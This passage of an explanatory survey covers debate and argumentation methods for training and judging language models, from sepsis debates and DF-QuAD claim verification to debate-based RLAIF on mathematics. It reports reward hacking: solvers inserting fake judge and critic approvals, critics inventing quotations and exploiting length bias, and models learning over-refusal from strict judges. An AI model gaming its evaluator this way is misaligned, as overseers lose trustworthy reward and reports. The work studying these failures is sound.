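Sukovic and Radanovic raise further problems with human judges. People tend to rate an argument as strong if they already find its conclusion plausible, especially when short of time, as paid labellers often are. Debaters rewarded for winning could learn to exploit such biases. Preferences from several people would also vary more than the single clinician's choice used here.

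### A fixed menu of true facts

The arguments in these debates are given, because a fixed procedure turns each of the 44 features into one possible piece of evidence. The debaters learn which pieces to present. They can't invent a test result, so the judge never has to check whether the evidence is true.

A one-sided selection of true facts can still mislead. The judge was trained on randomly chosen features, so it did not learn to treat a feature differently when a debater has picked it to win. By contrast, a doctor who heard only about the patient's blood pressure might ask why nobody had mentioned the lactate.

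The opponent is supposed to supply the facts a debater leaves out, and Kovařík and Carey work out when that is enough. If the right answer depends on no more features than each side can reveal, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. Each side here can reveal three features, so the guarantee no longer holds if the right treatment depends on four or more. Their proof also assumes a judge that draws the correct conclusion from whatever it sees. The judge here is unlikely to meet that assumption, since it scored 65% on random evidence.

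The menu also leaves out much of what doctors would say to each other. A debater can reveal that lactate is high, but can't explain why that matters, dispute the opponent's interpretation or suggest that a measurement is wrong. It also can't mention anything outside the data. One of Festor and colleagues' simulated patients had infected, leaky heart valves, so the physicians were more careful with both drugs. Neither debater could have mentioned the valves, because the 44 features are mostly vital signs, laboratory results and fluid totals.

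Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge this under the heading "Defining Arguments is Difficult". They call state features an easy choice and say it is hard to find arguments that are both clear and expressive, which limits where debate can be used. They suggest that debaters could instead support a decision by citing earlier courses of events. For tasks that involve text, the evidence could be sentences, paragraphs or references. A debater that could write its own sentences could bring up the heart valves, even for patients whose valves are healthy.

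## Training a language model to generate arguments

The debaters in the sepsis study could only choose among 44 facts about a patient. In inference-time argumentation, a method by Freedman and colleagues, a language model writes its own short arguments for and against a factual claim. A second model scores each argument, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict of true, false or uncertain. Freedman and colleagues trained both models on claims with known verdicts. Training the scorer raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, while training the writer, the part that uses reinforcement learning, raised it by at most 2.

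### How it differs from systems with given arguments

Freedman and colleagues contrast their method with two earlier ones. Gao and Toni used arguments to shape rewards in a simulated game, and Ward and colleagues used them to extend human feedback in a maze. Neither system generates its arguments or gives them graded strengths. A third system, from Gould and Toni's *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), learns how strong each argument is. But its arguments are labelled cases from the training data, each favouring its own label, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

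This use of language models is recent. Rago and colleagues surveyed argumentation and machine learning in 2024. The reinforcement learning studies they found relied heavily on simple simulations, and their survey excluded the fine-tuning of language models.

The generated arguments still have to fit a fixed structure, in which each one directly supports or attacks the claim and none responds to another argument. The model that writes them can put any number on either side, including none, so it determines the attacks as well as the arguments.

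### From scores to a verdict

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework extends Dung's framework by letting arguments support as well as attack each other, and by giving each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own. A formula then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

The formula here is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines supporters with strengths $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ into a single force:

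$$v^+ = 1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n)$$

Each further supporter closes part of the remaining gap to 1, and without supporters the force is 0. The attackers combine into $v^-$ in the same way. An argument with base score $\tau$ then has the strength

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)(v^+ - v^-) & \text{if } v^+ \ge v^- \\ \tau - \tau\,(v^- - v^+) & \text{if } v^+ < v^- \end{cases}$$

In inference-time argumentation the claim always starts at 0.5, so both lines reduce to $\sigma = \tfrac12(1 + v^+ - v^-)$. The claim counts as true if its strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain in between.

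Suppose the claim is that moderate coffee drinking lowers the risk of heart disease:

| Argument | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large studies find less heart disease among moderate coffee drinkers | supports | 0.8 |
| Coffee contains antioxidants | supports | 0.5 |
| The people in those studies may have been healthier to begin with | attacks | 0.6 |
| Caffeine temporarily raises blood pressure | attacks | 0.25 |

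The supporting force is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ and the attacking force is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$. The claim's strength is therefore $\tfrac12(1 + 0.2) = 0.6$, and the verdict is uncertain. A user who knows of a trial that contradicts the third argument could lower its score to 0. The attacking force would then fall to 0.25, the claim's strength would rise to 0.825, and the verdict would change to true.

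The formula is vulnerable to repetition. Three rewordings of an argument that scores 0.5 have a combined force of 0.875, enough to outweigh one objection that scores 0.8. AJAR's counting formula had a similar weakness, but a designer had to add the duplicates, whereas here the arguments are written by a model whose reward depends on the result.

### ArgLLMs, the untrained predecessor

ArgLLMs, an earlier system presented in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), uses the same formula. A language model with no extra training writes one supporting argument and one attacking argument for each claim, and scores both. A deeper version adds a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those. The verdict is true if the claim's strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

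The claim's starting value can be 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. The table shows the simpler version's percentage accuracy in some of the tests.

| Model and type of claim | Asked directly | Reasoning step by step | ArgLLM, start at 0.5 | ArgLLM, start at model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, common misconceptions | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
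| GPT-4o mini, multi-step general knowledge | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o, medical exam questions | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

ArgLLMs were about as accurate as the other methods only when they started from the model's confidence. With a neutral start, they were 4 to 11 points less accurate than asking the model directly. The second layer of arguments made little difference in either case.

The paper's opening example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, shows how much the starting score can matter. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. DF-QuAD can produce 0.75 from those scores only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the model's confidence alone would already have made the verdict true.

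An advantage of ArgLLMs is that people can contest a verdict by changing an argument's score or adding an argument. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. But the strength may not change. For example, if one supporting argument scores 1, the supporting force is already 1, so the other supporting arguments have no effect.

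GPT-4o did better without the arguments, and Freedman and colleagues suggested that training models for this task might help. Inference-time argumentation follows up on this suggestion. It also makes the task harder by adding the third verdict and always using the neutral start, so the model's confidence can affect the verdict only through the arguments and their scores.

### The writer's reward

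During training, the writer produces a set of arguments, a scorer that doesn't change rates them, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength $\sigma$. The reward depends on $\sigma$ and on the claim's correct label:

$$r(\text{true}) = \begin{cases} 100 & \sigma \ge \tfrac23 \\ 300\sigma - 100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r(\text{false}) = \begin{cases} 100 & \sigma \le \tfrac13 \\ 200 - 300\sigma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

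$$r(\text{uncertain}) = \begin{cases} 100 & \tfrac13 \le \sigma \le \tfrac23 \\ 200 - 600\,|\sigma - \tfrac12| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is 100 for any strength that gives the right verdict and falls to −100 at the far end of the scale. The arguments about coffee, with a strength of 0.6, would receive 80 if the claim's label were "true", 20 if it were "false" and 100 if it were "uncertain". Freedman and colleagues chose how steeply the reward falls so that the average reward over all possible strengths is the same for each label.

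Because of these slopes, the writer loses almost no reward when it narrowly misses the right verdict. A true claim that ends at 0.65 is wrongly judged uncertain, but the writer still earns 95. A writer that can't tell whether a claim is true or uncertain can aim for exactly 2/3, which earns 100 in both cases. If the three labels are equally common, it could even ignore the claims and aim for the same strength every time. Any strength between 1/3 and 2/3 would earn 67 on average, although only a third of the verdicts would be right.

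### How GRPO uses the reward

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, judges each output against the prediction of a second network, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. GRPO saves that expense by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Output $i$ gets the advantage

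$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes every word of an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

In inference-time argumentation, each output is a complete set of arguments for and against a claim. Training therefore makes a sound argument less probable if the rest of its set was poor, and only a large number of samples can correct this.

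*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question, while Freedman and colleagues sampled 2. With two outputs, the division preserves which one earned the higher reward but not the size of the difference. If a true claim ends at a strength of 0.6 with one set of arguments and 0.4 with the other, the rewards are 80 and 20, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the strengths are 0.60 and 0.59, the rewards are 80 and 77, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. If both sets lead to the right verdict, both earn 100 and the writer learns nothing from them.

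The division also causes a milder version of this problem in larger groups. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) omits the division from training because it favours prompts whose outputs earn nearly equal rewards.

### Training the scorer

The scorer is a language model with a small network on top. Its input is the claim, one argument and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim, and its output is a score from 0 to 1. It learns in two phases, neither of which uses reinforcement learning.

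The first phase trains only the small network. Its targets are the scores that the untrained language model gives when prompted directly, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the target. This phase serves only to give the scorer a sensible starting point.

In the second phase, the language model learns as well. The scorer rates all the arguments about a claim, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength from these ratings. The loss is the squared difference between this strength and the correct verdict, which counts as 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. If the coffee claim were true, the loss would be $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the program can compute how a small change in each score would affect this loss. In this case, it would then adjust the scorer to rate the supporters higher and the attackers lower.

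Training doesn't require labels for individual arguments, but the verdict doesn't show which arguments were good. Under the formula, a small rise in the score of the 0.8 supporter increases the claim's strength by a quarter of that amount, while the same rise for the 0.5 supporter increases it by only a tenth. Training therefore adjusts the score of the higher-scored argument more, whether or not it is the better argument.

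Two optional losses are meant to improve the scores. The consistency loss is the variance of the scores for several rewordings of one argument. The ranking loss uses four arguments ordered by quality and adds a penalty whenever an argument fails to outscore a weaker one by at least 0.1. GPT-5 wrote both the rewordings and the ranked arguments. Freedman and colleagues kept a ranked argument only if another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed its place in the order.

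### Claims, models and results

All the main experiments use Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. The training set has 1,000 claims, split evenly between the three labels. The first test set, TFU, has 750 claims, also evenly split. The second has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection, and 1,190 of them are false. Always answering "false" would be correct for about 68% of those claims, so Freedman and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three labels. Guessing scores about 33% on either test.

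The scorer in the table is the one that did best on separate validation claims. It was trained on arguments written by GPT-5, without the two optional losses.

| Writer | Scorer | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, model asked directly | – | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| none, model fine-tuned on the labels | – | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| none, model trained on the labels with GRPO | – | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| untrained | every argument scores 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
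| untrained | untrained | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| trained | untrained | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| untrained | trained | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| trained | trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training only the writer raised accuracy by 0.6 points on TFU, a difference of four or five claims, and by 2.0 points on AVeriTeC. Both gains are well within the margin of error. Training only the scorer raised accuracy by 9.2 points on TFU and 5.4 on AVeriTeC. Once the scorer was trained, also training the writer lowered accuracy slightly on both tests. Freedman and colleagues think this is because a scorer becomes calibrated to one style of argument, and they suggest training the two models together or in turn.

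The scorer also took much less time to train than the writer. Its second training phase took 10 to 20 minutes on three processors, while training the writer took 11 hours with a trained scorer and 19 hours with an untrained one.

The best system scored 1.8 points higher on TFU and 2.5 points lower on AVeriTeC than models that answer directly. Both differences are within the margin of error, so showing the arguments appears to have reduced accuracy little, if at all, after training. Before training, it had reduced accuracy by about 5 points on each test.

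The reinforcement learning may have been too limited to work. The writer trained with two samples per claim, which is very few, and made two passes through the data, whereas the model trained with GRPO to answer directly had four samples and three passes. Freedman and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from testing a wider range of settings.

### How much the gain depends on the settings

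The first training phase alone left accuracy almost unchanged, at 58.8% on TFU, so the gain came from the second phase. The size of the gain depended on choices that seem minor. The table shows the accuracy of the four trained scorers with DF-QuAD and with another formula, quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths on each side. For the coffee claim, quadratic energy gives 0.58 instead of 0.60. Each cell lists accuracy on TFU first, then on AVeriTeC.

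| Training arguments | Optional losses | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| by GPT-5 | no | 67.7%, 46.0% | 68.1%, 44.5% |
| by GPT-5 | yes | 58.4%, 46.6% | 68.0%, 45.8% |
| by Qwen | no | 58.8%, 41.5% | 56.8%, 46.4% |
| by Qwen | yes | 59.0%, 47.1% | 61.1%, 44.5% |

Adding the optional losses eliminated the whole gain on TFU with DF-QuAD but made no difference with quadratic energy. It's hard to see why two similar formulas would behave so differently, and chance may have played a part. The paper gives one result for each configuration, and its margins of error come from resampling, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

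Freedman and colleagues also repeated the scorer experiments with another model, Gemma 4. The recipe that had worked best with Qwen did not improve accuracy on TFU, which went from 49.2% to 49.1%. The best scorer for Gemma was trained on Gemma's own arguments. It improved on the best untrained system by 2.5 points on TFU and 3.4 on AVeriTeC but was still less accurate than asking Gemma directly.

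The TFU test has another weakness. Its true and false claims are general-knowledge statements, whereas its uncertain ones come from a collection of controversial debate topics, such as whether robots in manufacturing lead to better products. The training set also takes its uncertain claims from a separate source. A system could therefore do well by recognising the kind of claim, without weighing any arguments. AVeriTeC takes all its claims from one source, and no system reached 50% on it. That test is also hard because many of its claims are about news events and the models couldn't look anything up.

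### Good verdicts and good scores

The most accurate scorer on TFU was worse than the untrained model at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Freedman and colleagues measured how well the scores for four arguments on the same side matched their intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The untrained model reached 0.88, and the most accurate scorer reached 0.71. A scorer trained on Qwen's arguments without the optional losses fell to 0.53. With the optional losses, both kinds of scorer exceeded 0.9, but one of them lost its advantage in accuracy.

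Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic data may be partly responsible. Another possible reason is that the scorer was rating the claim instead of the argument. Its input always includes the claim, and the loss depends only on the verdict. If the scorer predicted from the claim alone that it was true, it could reduce its loss by giving every supporting argument a high score and every attacking argument a low one, regardless of their content. One could test this by giving the scorer irrelevant arguments and checking whether its verdicts stayed the same, but the paper reports no such test.

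Training made the scores more stable. Rewording an argument typically changed the untrained model's score by about 0.11 and the best scorer's by about 0.09.

### What a faithful explanation leaves out

Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction, because the verdict follows from the arguments, the scores and the formula. This is an advantage over a language model's written reasoning, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. But Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be faithful in this sense even if its arguments are false, and they warn that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict more believable.

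The reward also doesn't measure whether an argument is true. For example, the writer could support the claim that lightning can strike the same place twice by falsely stating that a strike leaves behind a charge that attracts the next one. If the scorer believed this, the writer would get the same reward as for a correct explanation.

The reward also favours one-sided arguments. If the coffee claim were true, the four arguments above would earn 80. Leaving out both attackers would raise the claim's strength to 0.95 and the reward to 100. One supporter with a score of 0.34 and no attackers would be enough for the full 100. For an uncertain claim, the writer could earn 100 with no arguments, because the claim's strength would stay at 0.5.

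The writer doesn't see the label, so to benefit from this it has to judge the claim itself before writing arguments to match. Even the untrained writer seems to do this. When every argument scores 0.5, only the number on each side affects the verdict. The verdict is then true in only two cases, when there are supporters and no attackers or when there are at least three supporters and one attacker. Counting arguments this way gave the right verdict for 55.5% of the TFU claims. Asking the model directly gave the right answer for 63.5%, so the numbers of arguments alone conveyed much of the model's judgement. The prompt encourages this by asking for arguments on a side only if there are valid and convincing ones.

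The explanation therefore faithfully shows how the arguments led to the verdict, but not why the writer produced those arguments. This matters most when the model is wrong, because a user can easily lower the score of a bad argument but has to think of a missing objection without help. The paper doesn't report how many arguments the trained writer produced on each side or how many were true, so it is unclear whether training made the writer more one-sided.

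### Which framework suits which decision

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested several methods on two tasks other than checking short claims from memory: predicting who wins a debate from its transcript and checking claims against retrieved documents. They used existing models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without training them.

ArgLLMs did badly on the debates. Over 2,186 questions, they were right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, compared with 74.4% for asking the model directly. Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.4%. It makes three changes:

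- The model writes its arguments from the viewpoints of the people who spoke in the debate.
- It scores separately how good each argument is and how well it bears on its target.
- The claim starts at a probability supplied by a second model, which specialises in choosing between given answers.

The second model was right 77.0% of the time by itself, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. Accuracy fell to 74.8% with a neutral start, and to 72.4% with a neutral start and no separate scores. That is still nearly 8 points better than ArgLLMs with the same kind of scoring and start, so the speakers' viewpoints probably account for most of the difference. But it is worse than asking the model directly, which was also true of the untrained systems of Freedman and colleagues.

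In another comparison, the DF-QuAD formula was more accurate than a language model. Han and colleagues had the model make decisions from the same arguments. It was right 73.9% of the time when given only the text, and 75.1% when also given the scores and the links between arguments. DF-QuAD, using the same scores, was right 78.4% of the time.

Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, applies Dung's attacks and grounded extension to retrieved documents. Each passage is an argument, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. These attacks can't form a cycle, so the grounded extension is never empty. A language model then assesses the claim using information about which passages the extension accepts. With ten passages per claim, the extension accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection, and so added nothing. Using the method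 only in the remaining cases improved on ordinary retrieval by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

On AVeriTeC, where Han and colleagues used only two labels, retrieving ten passages raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, and their argumentation method raised it to 80.5%. Retrieval therefore added four times as much accuracy as argumentation, although ordinary retrieval hardly helped on the other two collections. Freedman and colleagues name retrieval as a next step for inference-time argumentation.

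### Rewarding arguments without known verdicts

Inference-time argumentation uses no human-written arguments or ranking of values, but its training depends on 1,000 claims with known verdicts from human-curated collections. The method therefore can't be trained this way on questions without an agreed answer, where arguments would often be most useful.

One alternative is to reward the quality of the arguments themselves. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried this with moral dilemmas, assuming that a model that argues better will also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no course of action could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and those that won more comparisons earned more reward.

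The model judged arguments reasonably well, agreeing with human raters on 78.5% of the pairs for which it reached a stable preference in a separate collection of 15,000. But its answers changed mainly in style during training. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and "because" and "even if" became rarer.

The trained model was also more consistent. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options in difficult dilemmas, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But its judgement didn't improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted users' slanted descriptions of a situation more often. On a test of identifying the morals of fables, where there is a right answer, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

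## Debate between language models as the reward

A model can also earn its reward by winning an argument in front of a judge, without a formula to weigh the arguments or a known verdict to compare with. *AI safety via debate* proposed this in 2018, when language models could not yet argue well enough to test it. Two AI systems would answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person would then decide which one gave the most useful true information. Training would reward the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped this would encourage honesty, since their central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

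An example with prime numbers shows how a judge could supervise work far beyond its own ability. One debater states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. The opponent picks that half, and the first debater has to split it the same way. After about 30 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

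### Training against an AI judge

Training produces too many answers for people to judge, so developers often use a language model instead. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), that model's judgment is the reward. The main danger is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes to score well without doing the task well. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

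In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. They used competition mathematics so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. A solver reads a problem and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
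3. A judge reads everything and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes are for the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge solve the problems itself, it got about two thirds of them right. The solver started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it.

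One comparison was ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters after training. They therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions improve.

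### Telling progress from hacking

A rising reward can mean better solutions or a more easily fooled judge. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The judge accepts $a$ correct answers and rejects $b$, and it accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is correct scores 0.

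Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.73. If the solver becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, the judge might accept 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones. The average reward would then rise to 0.94 and the coefficient would fall to 0.34.

### What happened to accuracy

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
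|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | accuracy held steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45% of the gap between the two comparisons. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness of the accuracy more important. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

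They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and concede that their statistics overstate the certainty because several attempts at the same problem are not independent. To keep debate training stable, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. This confounds the comparison, because slower learning alone might delay reward hacking, and they report no run without a critic at the lower rate.

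Still, the solver's behaviour differed in ways that slower learning doesn't obviously explain. Without a critic, it learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One problem concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile, to which the boss adds nine letters one by one during the day. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be done or might arrive later. The solution included invented comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the solution, although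 the judge's own summary of it put letter 9 last instead of first.

The solver did not develop these habits when there was a critic. In one debate, it derived a lower bound for a sum and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic objected that no three positive numbers reached it, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. In another, the critic made up a flaw in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

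### Keeping the critic in check

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long texts. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players. A word limit prevents this, but it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

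Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training. Later it rarely conceded, because it earned reward only when the judge voted against the solver.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply to the critique, its accuracy came close to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage.

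It is unclear whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than ordinary RLAIF. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, suggests that learning may matter little. Instead of training, the group sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then estimated what would happen if each side used the ones that worked best on the judge. Having a critic reduced overfitting to the judge in coding and formal proofs, but choosing better critiques made almost no difference.

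That study covered only 28 questions and could only select from what the models already wrote. Arcadia Alignment points out that reinforcement learning may favour tricks that work on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that learns alongside the solver may adapt to these tricks.

### A critic that knows the answer but can't convince

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, but this doesn't show that the critic stopped improving, because the solver was improving at the same time. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic improved clearly for about the first quarter of training and the solver for about the first 40%.

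To find out whether the critic could do better, they trained it with the correct answers while the solver stayed fixed:

- **Classifying solutions:** the critic earned reward for correctly judging whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems.
- **Convincing the judge:** the critic earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. It improved only slowly.

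So the model could learn to recognise wrong answers, but had trouble convincing the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first assessment too rarely. The task is also harder than a critic's usual one, because the model has to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

Another difficulty they mention is that the verdict depends on the final answer, not the reasoning. A flawed solution can still end with the right number, so after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

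*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which trained no models, found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge took its disagreement as evidence without checking it. The experiments of Kenton and colleagues suggest that training can produce the critic's advantage more easily than the judge's checking.

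### What changes without a formal framework

*AI safety via debate* includes an example debate about where to go on holiday, in which one side proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If each statement attacks the one before it, Dung's grounded extension contains the proposal of Bali and the reply about the express service. Anyone can recompute this result, and someone who disagrees with it has to add an argument or dispute an attack.

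A language-model judge could read the same four statements and choose Alaska. Nobody can derive its verdict from the arguments, and its eight votes on one transcript often differ. Running the judge again produces another verdict but doesn't check the first. The judge also lacks the guarantee in inference-time argumentation that a stronger argument won't hurt its own side.

The judge also tries to solve the problem, so its verdict may not depend on the debate at all. Its written explanation may not accurately describe how it reached the verdict, as the misplaced letter 9 shows.

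In return, nobody has to write the arguments or specify which ones attack each other. The objection about the three positive numbers applied to one solution, so no expert could have listed it beforehand. The same procedure could in principle train models to summarise long documents or do open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics, and they warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in these other areas.

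People may benefit more from debates than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser did not help. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

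### How a judge's mistakes spread

Because the judge's verdict is the reward, the model learns directly from the judge's errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured the effects of learning from such errors in experiments without debate. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

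A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. One judge then accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability above 98% of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%. Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly named the capital of a former state 12 times, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

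After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions it had not been trained on. It could still name 94% of them when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". With a more lenient grader, changing only the 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because all five had the same uncertainty.

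Wrong answers that a judge accepted had a much smaller effect, because the model mostly memorised them for that one question. Only errors about a whole type of question spread to other questions. Kenton and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models that learned to please the judge pleased it nearly as well on new problems. In their view, the judge's weaknesses are probably the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

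A critic might catch isolated errors, but the critic in the mathematics experiments was rewarded only for rejections, so it would have received no reward for defending "Rome".

### Giving the judge less to decide

Narrowing what a judge checks can limit its influence. In *RLAC* (2025), a trained critic reads a model's answer and names one criterion that the answer should meet. An external validator, such as a program, checks only that criterion, and the result determines the reward. Writing in capital letters doesn't help the critic if the validator finds that the answer meets the criterion. But the method needs a validator for every criterion the critic names, and a fault the critic overlooks doesn't lower the reward.

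Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a form of debate with mathematical guarantees. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The first model then picks the smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a stronger model can check what is left. Honest play is the best strategy in theory, but in training the models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play.

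Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find a strategy that is optimal in theory. They used models with only about a billion parameters, so more capable ones might do better. But the proof assumes that both players respond to each other almost perfectly, and training doesn't ensure that, whatever the model's size.
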